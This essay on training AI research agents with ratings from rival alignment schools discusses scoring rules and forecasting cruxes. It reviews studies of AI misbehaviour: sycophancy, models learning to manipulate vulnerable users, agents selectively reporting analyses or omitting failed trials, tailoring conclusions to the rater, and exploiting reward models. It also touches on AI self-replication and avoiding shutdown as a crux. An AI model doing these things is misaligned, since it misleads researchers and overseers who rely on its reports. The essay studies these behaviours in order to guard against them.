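In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method to study disagreement about AI risk. It published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The sceptics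 worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group a median of 31.

| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the debate did not cause all of the small convergence.

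Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. No crux explained most of the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or about 5%. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

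Longer-term expectations seemed to matter more. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, using a broader definition that included large falls in population or well-being.

The split resembles the one between theoretical and experimental schools, since the sceptics distrusted many-step theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. Alignment researchers have more in common than these two groups did, so they might find better cruxes. But the schools' main disagreement is also about systems that don't exist yet.

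No adversarial collaboration between rival schools of alignment research seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. The nearest case may be OpenAI and Anthropic's safety tests of each other's models. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the aim was to find blind spots in each company's own evaluations. That is useful, but different from testing predictions on which two schools disagree.

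### Rewarding accurate predictions

Suppose a policy writes a paper about a training method that halves deception in a current model, and claims that the method will also halve deception in the next model. The experimental school gives this claim a probability of 0.8, and the theoretical school gives it 0.3. Both schools register these probabilities, a neutral team runs the test, and the method halves deception in the next model.

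The Brier rule scores a forecast by its squared error:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The experimental school's error is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the theoretical school's is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If the method had failed, the errors would have been 0.64 and 0.09.

The rule encourages honesty. A school that believes the true probability is q expects an error of

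(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. If theorists believe 0.3 but report 0.1 to make the paper look worse, they add 0.04 to their expected error.

A developer could use these errors to weight the schools, much as with seed questions, but the policy also needs a reward of its own. Paying it whenever a claim proves true would encourage claims that everyone already believes. Instead, the policy could register its own forecast r and earn the amount by which it beats m, the average of the schools' forecasts:

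reward = (m − o)² − (r − o)²

In the example, the schools' average forecast, m, is 0.55. If the policy forecasts 0.9, it earns 0.19 when the method works and loses 0.51 when the method fails. If the true probability is 0.9, its average reward is (0.9 − 0.55)², or about 0.12. It would earn nothing if m were also 0.9, so the policy can expect a reward only if it knows something that m doesn't reflect.

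The policy could also earn this reward by predicting trivia, such as how a model responds to an oddly worded prompt that neither school has thought about. Both schools would therefore have to agree that a claim matters before it counts toward the reward.

The policy might also try many versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is about 64%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that cheap reruns make this kind of search easy, and that researchers can search first and then register only the final version. It proposes that they also disclose their earlier trials. A policy might leave some out, so the neutral team should rerun the experiment on new data instead of relying on the policy's results.

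### Rewarding tests that separate the schools

A developer could instead reward the policy for designing tests on which the schools' predictions differ. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that forecasts made before an experiment can show where groups disagree and help researchers decide how to use their resources.

The simplest reward for a test is the squared difference between the two schools' forecasts. In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25. If one school's forecast is exactly right, its expected squared error will also be 0.25 lower than its rival's. Someone who began by thinking the two schools equally likely to be right would become 73% confident in the experimental school if the method worked, and 22% confident if it failed. A test with forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 would earn only 0.01.

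But the schools can disagree about a result that has little to do with their main dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues' "value of discrimination" addresses this by measuring how much an answer would change the difference between two people's beliefs, on average. Suppose the main question is whether safety methods developed on current models will work on far more capable ones. The experimental school thinks this 80% likely and the theoretical school 20%, a gap of 60 points. Both schools say beforehand how they would respond to two possible tests:

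| Test | School | Forecast of a positive result | Belief if positive | Belief if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experimental | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A | Theoretical | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| B | Experimental | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| B | Theoretical | 30% | 55% | 5% |

Test A would change both schools' beliefs but leave them 60 points apart whatever the result. Test B would reduce the gap to 35 points either way. More generally, if both schools give a result the same probability, and the same school remains more confident afterwards, the gap cannot shrink on average. Conflicting predictions are therefore valuable when they concern a result that would change both schools' minds.

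Test B would remove 42% of the gap, far more than the 5% that Rosenberg and colleagues calculated for one of their best questions. The 42% figure also assumes that schools will update as they promised, which the Cogitate theorists' reactions make doubtful.

A school could also avoid a test it expects to lose by misreporting its forecast. If the theorists raise theirs from 0.3 to 0.8, the disagreement disappears and the policy gets no reward for proposing the test. The Brier rule would penalise the false forecast only if someone ran the test anyway. A developer could discourage this by running a random sample of proposed tests, including some on which the schools seem to agree.

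### Limits of registered tests

Few disputes between schools produce conflicting predictions that anyone can test soon. Two schools may both expect a method to halve deception in a current model and disagree only about whether that matters. Rewarding a policy for testable disagreements would steer it away from such questions and again favour research with measurable results.

A failed prediction also may not settle the dispute, because the prediction depends on other assumptions as well as the theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change which brain areas a theory points to and keep its mathematical core. Alignment theorists could similarly say that a model was too weak to show the danger they predicted.

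Schools are sometimes right to change an assumption after an unfavorable result. To separate good reasons from excuses, each school could register beforehand the conditions under which it would discount a result. If theorists register that a result counts only if the model can detect when someone is testing it, the neutral team can check this before running the main experiment. A theorist who later gives a different reason for discounting the result may still be right, but the developer should count the registered prediction as a failure.

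Tests like these are also slow. Planning for the Cogitate study began in March 2018, and its first results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. According to McQueen and Müller, the team was still releasing results from its second experiment in July 2026. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues only recently published the plan for testing the theories in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026). By contrast, Chen and colleagues' AI agents trained a model with a new method in about half an hour.

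Tests on AI models would usually be much quicker than brain scans, but the schools would still have to agree on them. The Cogitate theorists spent nine months discussing theirs. Ye and Benton's direct training used at most on the order of 100,000 graded plans, and experts could not negotiate that many tests. A developer could train models to predict each school's forecasts, use those predictions as the routine reward, and have the schools forecast and test a small sample of proposals. The policy might learn to exploit errors in the forecasting models, so the sample would have to include some of the policy's highest-scoring proposals.

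### Disputes that experiments cannot settle

For theoretical disputes, McQueen and Müller propose a procedure based on concessions. An advocate and a critic of a theory agree on its weak points and on what would change their minds. The critic then states the strongest version of the theory, under the advocate's supervision, before developing objections. The advocate tries to answer these objections using only ideas already published in the theory's defence. The collaboration succeeds if the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas, or if the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has answered an objection.

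McQueen and Müller developed the procedure over several years while examining each other's theories. In one project, they and a neutral mediator found that a proposed link between consciousness and quantum physics needed far more complicated equations than expected. An AI system could act as the critic of a theory about advanced AI and earn a reward when the theory's advocate concedes that an objection requires a revision. Such a concession is better evidence than a high rating from the critic's own school, because the advocate has a reason to resist it.

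The reward would depend heavily on the advocate, since a stubborn one might never concede. The procedure also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate small concessions, because they can publish only if somebody concedes or finds a new argument. A neutral mediator could check whether a revision was substantial, but that would again require expert judgment about theory.

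## AI research agents that write for the rater's school

The earlier examples assumed that the policy writes the same paper whoever rates it. But a policy that can tell which school a rater belongs to can get a higher reward by tailoring the paper to that school. Any good writer does some tailoring for an audience, but it can also make the research misleading.

### Framing, topics and conclusions

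Suppose an AI research agent tests a training method and finds that it halves deception on familiar tasks but has no effect on unfamiliar ones. The agent might begin its report with the experiment's design if the rater is an experimentalist, or with the assumption being tested, put in the rater's own vocabulary, if the rater is a theorist. Adapting the report this way is ordinary good communication as long as readers of both versions would agree on what the experiment found.

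Framing becomes a problem when it changes how certain the results seem. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), language models acting as reviewers compared reworded versions of 126 papers. Five of the models significantly preferred confident, native-sounding English to hesitant, non-native English, by a ratio of up to 9.1 to 1. A policy rated by such reviewers would learn to write confidently, and readers might then trust its results more than the data justify.

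The policy could also choose topics that the school likes. That is fine if a theorist has asked for theory, but not if the developer wants to know which questions most need work. Each paper might be sound even if the policy avoids every question the rater dislikes. A policy that tested a school's favourite method only where it was likely to succeed would write accurate papers that together overstate how well the method works.

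Changing the conclusion corrupts the research itself. Suppose the policy gives experimentalists a paper concluding that a method works and gives theorists one concluding that it doesn't. The experimentalists start out 70% confident that it works and the theorists 30%, and both expect such papers to be right four times in five. After reading, the experimentalists are 90% confident and the theorists 10%, so the gap has doubled although neither school has learned anything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which people treat examples chosen to fit their hypothesis as a fair sample and become overconfident.

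Sycophancy means agreeing with someone at the expense of good judgment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue, the answer moves towards the cue, and the answer gets worse as a result. If a theorist points out a real flaw in an experiment and the policy withdraws its claim, that isn't sycophancy, because the answer has improved.

### When tailoring pays

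Let Rₛ(y) be the reward that school s would give paper y, and let P(s | cues) be the probability that the rater belongs to school s, given whatever the policy can see. The policy earns the most on average by writing the paper that maximises

Σₛ P(s | cues) · Rₛ(y)

If the cues identify the school with certainty, the policy's expected reward is simply that school's reward. Otherwise, it also depends on how likely the policy is to guess the school correctly. Suppose a result scores 9 when framed for the right school, 4 when framed for the wrong one, and 7 with both schools when framed neutrally. If the guess is right with probability b, the expected score from tailoring is 9b + 4(1 − b), or 4 + 5b.

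| Chance that the guess is right | Average reward for tailoring | Reward for the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 7 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 7 |
| 75% | 7.75 | 7 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 7 |

Tailoring therefore raises the expected score when the agent is more than 60% sure of the rater's school. If the neutral version scored 8 instead, the threshold would rise to 80%, so agents have less reason to tailor when raters reward neutral writing.

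If theorists usually rate the responses to requests that cite theorists, the policy will learn to answer those requests in the way theorists reward, even if it doesn't reason about schools.

Tailoring can raise the average score even when the agent has no cue to the rater's school. In a pool of 16 raters with ten experimentalists, a randomly chosen rater is an experimentalist 62.5% of the time. Writing for experimentalists then scores about 7.1 on average, slightly more than the neutral version. A policy trained on a single school's reward model always has the same audience, which may be why the language-model raters in *TIGER* tended to prefer ideas from their own policies.

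### How the rater's school leaks

The prompt may reveal the rater's school by naming the rater's team or using one school's vocabulary. The topic is also a cue if the developer sends each paper to people qualified to judge it, since theorists will then rate most of the papers with theorems. If the prompt lists papers to build on, the list suggests whose work the rater respects.

Past feedback probably reveals the most, since it shows the rater's standards directly. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a way to simulate a person's choices from their earlier judgments. A language model sees some of those judgments and predicts whether the person would prefer one of two new answers over the other, and then which one. A policy with access to a rater's old reviews could make the same kind of prediction before it writes.

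Several weak cues can together make tailoring worthwhile. Suppose the schools are the same size and a certain citation is 1.4 times as likely to appear when the rater is an experimentalist. That citation alone raises the probability that the rater is an experimentalist to only 58%, which is too low for the agent to benefit from tailoring its writing. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises it to 66%, which is high enough.

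### Sycophancy in current models

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Perez and colleagues were the first to show sycophancy on a large scale, in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues later traced it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used Perez's tasks to show that sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions.

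*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on simulated user feedback learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with the rest. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A policy could presumably learn to recognise a rater's school in the same way, especially as each school makes up much more than 2% of a rater pool.

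Newer models still follow false claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four of them multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it seemed to come from a reliable source, and gave such sources more weight than the user. In a comparison that also included corrections of wrong answers, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from a credible source much less often (27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5), so its resistance partly reflects a general tendency to keep its original answer.

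Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models treated it as information and weren't trying to please the user. But the researchers had told the models that only correctness affected the score. In a separate task where points depended on who received the answer, the models did take the recipient into account. Ratings from rival schools would likewise make the reward depend on who reads the answer.

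Training a base model further seems to add a different kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. A policy that revises its papers after a rater's objections could therefore be especially prone to abandoning correct conclusions.

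*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and that the rate hardly changed when users described themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. Models might therefore defer to expert raters about as much as to anyone else. But the study only added self-descriptions to short questions, whereas a real expert could give a plausible argument for a mistaken view.

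Models can also go along with a faulty premise in technical work. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of maths problems built to contain contradictions.

### Agents that analyse data

No study seems to have tested whether AI agents tailor alignment research to rival schools. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave models the same data to analyse but different cues about the result.

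Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created hospital price data in which mergers raised prices by a known amount. They asked 14 models to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. When the user wanted to show no rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much smaller estimates than they did for the neutral request. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording often shifted most. The user's stated aim resembles a cue about what a rater wants, but the prompt also told the model to use the data "to show this effect", so some of the shift may be obedience to that instruction.

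Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found that larger models and reasoning models were better at resisting users' views in conversation. An analysis, however, may give a capable model more ways to reach the desired answer, because the model can choose among many defensible methods.

A stated belief has a less consistent effect than a request. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The gap between agents was near zero in the first round, grew as they chose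 what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, so a rater who reads only the finished paper would probably miss the belief's influence.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* and found that a stated belief had no detectable effect on estimates or verdicts. When they told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that supported it rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. In many of these runs, Claude Code never stated a rule for what would count as support. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, the share of supporting runs rose only from 15% to 25%.

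Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from what they measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide any bias in choosing one to report. They also had only 20 runs per condition. Claude Code's support rose from two runs to five when it was given the belief, but 20 runs are usually too few to detect a real increase of that size.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also found that asking agents to find support for a hypothesis affected their conclusions more than telling them whether it was plausible. Across three datasets, support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents strongly encouraged to find support. Telling agents only that it was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

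In all these experiments, the cue described either the agent's own belief or what the user wanted, and nobody trained the agents on ratings from people who held those views. Such training would reward the preferred conclusion thousands of times, so it could affect agents more like a user's request than a stated belief.

### A direct test

A developer could measure tailoring by giving agents identical data and changing only the cue about the rater. The data should have a known answer, like Allen and Peterson's. For example, the developer could simulate results in which a training method reduces deception by 20% on familiar tasks and has no effect on unfamiliar ones. The developer would tell one group of agents that an experimentalist will rate the paper, tell another that a theorist will, and tell a third nothing about the rater. Further groups could receive only indirect cues, such as a list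 of cited authors.

The cue should identify the rater but not say what the rater thinks of the result, because an expert's opinion can be legitimate evidence. As a control, *BASIL* (2025) compares a user's belief with the same belief held by a third party. A similar control here could tell some agents that a theorist is interested in the paper but will not rate it. If their conclusions differ from those of agents whose rater is a theorist, the reward is probably the reason.

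Each agent would report its estimate, verdict and confidence in a fixed format, so that differences in vocabulary aren't mistaken for differences in conclusions. The developer should also keep every analysis each agent runs. Testing the agents on a second dataset, with the results randomly shuffled so that the method has no effect, would help isolate bias. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data this way, and agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions.

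If 40% of agents with one cue and 60% with the other say the method works, about 100 runs per cue would usually be enough to detect the difference. Miao and colleagues report a cost of $1.68 per analysis, so 200 runs would cost about $340. Running the test before and after training on the schools' ratings would show how much of the tailoring the training caused. To measure topic choice, the developer could let the agents propose their own follow-up studies and compare the proposals across cues.

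### Defences

The simplest defence is to hide the rater's school from the policy, by choosing the rater at random after the policy has finished and removing cues from the request. In the example, this makes the neutral version the better choice if each school supplies half the raters, but not if one school supplies more than 60%. Random assignment also means some theorists will rate experiments they are less qualified to judge.

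Telling the policy to ignore the rater's school is unlikely to be enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that instructions to ignore biasing information did not remove its influence and sometimes moved answers further from those the model gave without it. Letting the model consult a copy of itself that had never seen the information worked much better, although the model sometimes overrode the copy in the user's favour. They tested only GPT-4.1 and a small open model, so newer models may follow such instructions better.

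Adding a rater from a second school removes the incentive to tailor papers, even when the policy knows both raters, because a tailored paper averages 6.5 and a neutral one 7. To remove the incentive, the developer needs to send more than 80% of papers to a second rater if the reward is the average of the two scores, or more than 40% if it is the lower score. Using the lower score lets either school block results, so the second school should judge only soundness.

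Neutral rewriting removes differences in vocabulary and tone but leaves the topic and conclusion unchanged. It had no clear effect on one rater's preferences in *TIGER*, though it could matter more with reviewers like those in *Style over Substance?*. The rewriter would have to preserve the level of certainty in the paper's claims, since "may reduce deception" and "reduces deception" are different claims.

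The best way to protect the conclusion is to record it before any agent is told which school will read the paper. One agent would analyse the data and record its estimate and verdict. A second would then write the paper for that school, and a checker would confirm that the paper reports the recorded conclusion. The first agent should also commit to a decision rule before it sees the data, which would have made it harder for Claude Code to change its verdict while its estimates stayed the same.

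A selective analysis can still follow a registered rule. Miao and colleagues suggest having many agents analyse the same data and calculating what share of plausible analyses would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied this to the human teams' immigration results, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%. A developer could mark down papers with results this extreme, or at least ask for an explanation. This would be harder for theoretical papers, which may have no set of alternative analyses to sample.

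Separating the two agents also fails if the developer trains both on the school's ratings, because the first agent would then learn which conclusions earn high ratings on average, even without knowing who will read a particular paper. The first agent's reward should depend on how accurately it analyses data with known answers, and only the writer's reward should depend on the school's rating. The developer would still have to decide who chooses the topics, because an agent rewarded by one school will tend to choose that school's questions.

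## How a dominant school could entrench itself

Agents that keep choosing one school's questions can eventually change who is available to rate their work. Suppose most raters belong to the experimental school. Their ratings shape the reward, so the agents produce mostly experimental work. Newcomers learn the field from this work, and many come to see experiments as the normal way to do alignment research. Some later become raters, and the experimental majority grows. This can happen even if every rater is honest, and whether or not the experimental school is right.

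Nobody appears to have measured this loop in alignment research, so the evidence comes from a simple model and from other fields.

### An illustrative model

Let x be the experimental school's share of the raters. Its share of the agents' output is

y = xᵇ / ( xᵇ + (1 − x)ᵇ )

where b measures how strongly training magnifies a majority. If b is 1, the output matches the split among raters. If b is 2, a school with 60% of the raters gets 69% of the output. In each round, a fraction k of the raters leave, and their replacements join the two schools in proportion to output, so the school's next share of raters is

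(1 − k) · x + k · y

If b is 2 and k is 0.3, a 60% share becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.69, or about 63%. The table continues the calculation for several values of b.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 60% | 63% | 71% |
| 2 | 57% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 54% | 60% | 79% | 93% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% | 95% | 99% |

Near an even split, each round multiplies a school's lead by about 1 + k(b − 1). The lead therefore grows if b is above 1 and shrinks if b is below 1, while k affects only how fast this happens.

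In the earlier example of pooled training, b equals 1/β, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. With β at 0.1, b is 10, which is why a 60% majority ended up with 98% of the output. If each school had a separate research stream, b would be 1 with compute divided in proportion to each school's raters, and 0 with compute divided equally.

That example also assumed that the original policy was equally likely to write an experiment or a theorem. If it wrote two experiments for every theorem and b were 2, the experimental school would grow from any starting share above one third. A language model's existing tendencies could therefore determine which school takes over.

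The model leaves out a lot, including that newcomers also learn from supervisors and from their own results, and that some react against whichever school is dominant. The real values of b and k are unknown.

### Growth because a school is right

A school can also grow because its work is better. If evidence were driving the change, the better school would gain members even if it started in the minority. In the model with b = 2, however, a school that starts with 40% of the raters shrinks towards nothing no matter how good its work is.

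A developer can't observe what would have happened with a different majority, but could compare two groups of newcomers. One group would see the results of tests that both schools had agreed on, without reading the agents' papers. The other would learn the field from those papers in the usual way. If both groups come to favour the experimental school, evidence is probably part of the reason. If only the second group does, the loop is a more likely explanation.

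Both causes can operate at once. A school might win its majority by being right about current models, then keep growing even on the questions about future systems that it gets wrong.

### A panel that reproduced itself

British economics is a case with human raters. From 1992, the funding councils distributed over 90% of their research money according to ratings by panels of academics. Lee, Pham and Gu (2012), in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, studied the four rounds from 1992 to 2008. They argue that departments hired mainstream economists and steered research towards journals that the panel was thought to respect. The heads of those departments then helped nominate the next panel. Of the 30 economists who served on the panels, 28 were mainstream.

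Heterodox economics, meaning work outside the mainstream theory, fell from 3.2% of submissions in a sample of 21 departments in 1992 to 1.0% of all submissions in 2008. Lee and colleagues also counted where heterodox economists worked:

| Place of work | 1996–2000 | 2002–03 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics departments with a research rating | 83 | 48 | 33 |
| Other economics departments | 47 | 58 | 45 |
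| Outside economics departments | 24 | 48 | 57 |
| Total | 154 | 154 | 135 |

The total fell by only 12%, while the number in rated departments fell by 60%. Heterodox economics evidently survived, but mostly where it had little influence on the panel or on students at leading departments.

The study can't show how much of the decline the ratings caused, because it has no comparison with a similar country that lacked them. Heterodox economists were a small minority from the start, and the decline might partly reflect a fair judgment of their work. According to Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'*, Lee described himself as heterodox, so he had a stake in the question.

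Some evidence suggests that British economics improved. *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* used citations to identify 450 leading articles from 2008 to 2014 and found that Britain had produced 12% of them, up from 10% in the previous assessment period. But the difference is nine articles, which could easily be chance, and citations partly measure approval from the same mainstream. Oswald's earlier *World-Leading Research and its Measurement* found that over a quarter of Britain's leading articles came from outside the half-dozen best-known departments, and suggested that concentrating money in a few places might be a mistake.

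### Narrowing when people learn from AI

In alignment research, AI systems would produce much of the work that newcomers learn from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a similar exchange between one AI model and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps receiving new, noisy measurements. The AI learns from people's beliefs, people learn from the AI, and both treat what they hear as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer when

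(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, everyone converges on the truth. With 16 people and equal trust in both directions, the threshold is a trust of 0.25, where 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. This threshold is comparable to b = 1 in the model of schools, because the feedback amplifies itself above either one. A developer who treated newcomers' approval as fresh evidence for the agents' work would make the same double-counting mistake.

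Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions, and they converged near one extreme on each of four topics. The simulation gave them no new evidence, so it probably exaggerates how easily real researchers would converge.

Data from real users gave mixed results. In a year of conversations with ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Diversity also tended to turn downward when a new version was released. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

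Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread. Papers that used AI spread 4.63% less widely than papers that did not. Papers citing the same AI-assisted work also cited one another 22% less than papers citing the same conventional work.

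Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, so individuals have a reason to use it even if it narrows their field. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which resembles the advantage measurable work has in ratings.

These figures compare two groups of papers, so they do not show that science as a whole narrowed by 4.63%. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, most of the period studied came before large language models, and the study excluded computer science and mathematics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish causation.

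Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, took more care to separate papers that use AI from those that only mention it. Across 227 million works, they also found AI-supported research concentrated in a few topics. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with greater novelty as well as more citations, depending on how researchers adopt it. The findings are compatible, because individual papers can be more original while the papers as a group cover fewer topics. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) adds that the narrowing need not be bad, since a field might be concentrating on its most productive questions. None of these studies recorded which school a researcher belonged to, so they are only indirect evidence about entrenchment.

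### What could break the loop

A failed prediction can change raters' minds, but the longer the loop has run, the more of them would have to switch schools to restore an even split. In the example with b at 2, the experimental school has 66% of the raters after two rounds, and a quarter of its members would have to switch. After ten rounds, nearly half would.

Failures also have to appear in the literature. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science and reports that language models sharply raised the share whose abstracts contained no null results. If research agents also leave out their own failures, newcomers will see fewer reasons to doubt the dominant school.

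A serious incident is harder to ignore, but it may not help the minority school. Heterodox economists had long argued that economies can become unstable without an outside shock, and the 2008 financial crisis seemed to support them. Yet LSE's *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021) describes economics continuing to narrow in the UK's 2014 research assessment. After an accident with a deceptive AI, theorists might say that experiments had missed the real problem, and experimentalists might say that the field needed more of them.

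Outside funders can keep a minority school alive, much as other departments employed heterodox economists. To weaken the loop, however, some of the people they support have to become raters. Suppose a fraction u of new raters comes from outside the loop and is evenly divided between the schools. In the model, an even split is then stable only if

(1 − u) · b < 1

More than half of new raters must come from outside when b is 2, and more than 90% when b is 10. A smaller share of outside raters still keeps the minority from disappearing. For example, if b is 2 and a fifth of new raters come from outside, the majority levels off at about 89%.

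New entrants can also change a field when its leaders leave. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figures had survived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by other people rose by 8.6%. The increase was largest, about 38%, among papers that reached the top 1% for citations.

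Most of the new authors were outsiders who worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Only six of the 452 scientists had recently sat on a major funding panel or edited a journal, so their reputations probably deterred outsiders more than any deliberate blocking. Entry seemed weaker where close collaborators still controlled funding or journals. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results outside the life sciences, and a highly cited paper is not necessarily correct.

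Automated research could weaken this kind of renewal. A reward model trained on a rater's ratings keeps rewarding the same things after the rater retires, until the developer retrains it. The developer should therefore date each rating, so that it can give old ratings less weight or check what happens without them.

### Safeguards

Reserving seats for a minority school limits the majority's share of raters but may have little effect on the research. If theorists always have 30% of the seats and b is 10, experiments still make up more than 99.9% of the output. The developer would also have to reserve some of the output for theory or train separate policies.

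The minority school should choose who fills its seats. The British economics panels had to include members from Scotland, Wales and the newer universities, but no rule required them to include different schools of thought. According to Lee and colleagues, an association of heterodox economists nominated several people for the 2014 panel, and none was appointed. Reserved seats also become hard to fill if few newcomers learn the minority's methods.

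A developer could recruit some raters who trained without AI-written work. They would be less likely to have absorbed the agents' standards, but if agents wrote most of the research, these raters might not know the field well enough to judge it. It may be more practical to give newcomers equal amounts of reading from each school. In the model, if this made new raters divide evenly between the schools, the pool would move back towards balance. Someone would still have to choose the reading, and the smaller school might have little good recent work to include.

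Schools that have been dropped from the rater pool could rate a random sample of papers every year, plus some of the papers that earned the highest rewards. They may dislike most of what they read, so the developer would learn more from the trend in their scores than from the level. If their importance scores fall but their soundness scores do not, the field's priorities have probably moved away from theirs. If their soundness scores also fall, the agents may be exploiting errors that the dominant school's raters share.

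Current raters could also rescore a fixed set of old papers. If a theorem's score drops even though nobody has found a flaw in it or learned anything new about its relevance, the pool's standards have probably shifted.

Measures of topic diversity can give a cheaper warning. Qiu and colleagues arrange concepts in a tree, with specific ideas grouped into broader clusters. For two concepts drawn at random from a set of texts, they find the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and c is the number in that cluster, diversity is

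1 − log( average of T/c ) / log T

In a tree of 1,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest cluster containing each pair is the whole tree, and about 0.67 if that cluster has 100 concepts.

Experimentalists alone could study hundreds of different failures, so a high diversity score would not prove that several schools were contributing. The choice of measure also matters, because Qiu and colleagues' measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. Diversity is probably more useful as a warning than as a reward, because a policy could earn the reward by writing about odd topics that no school thinks important.

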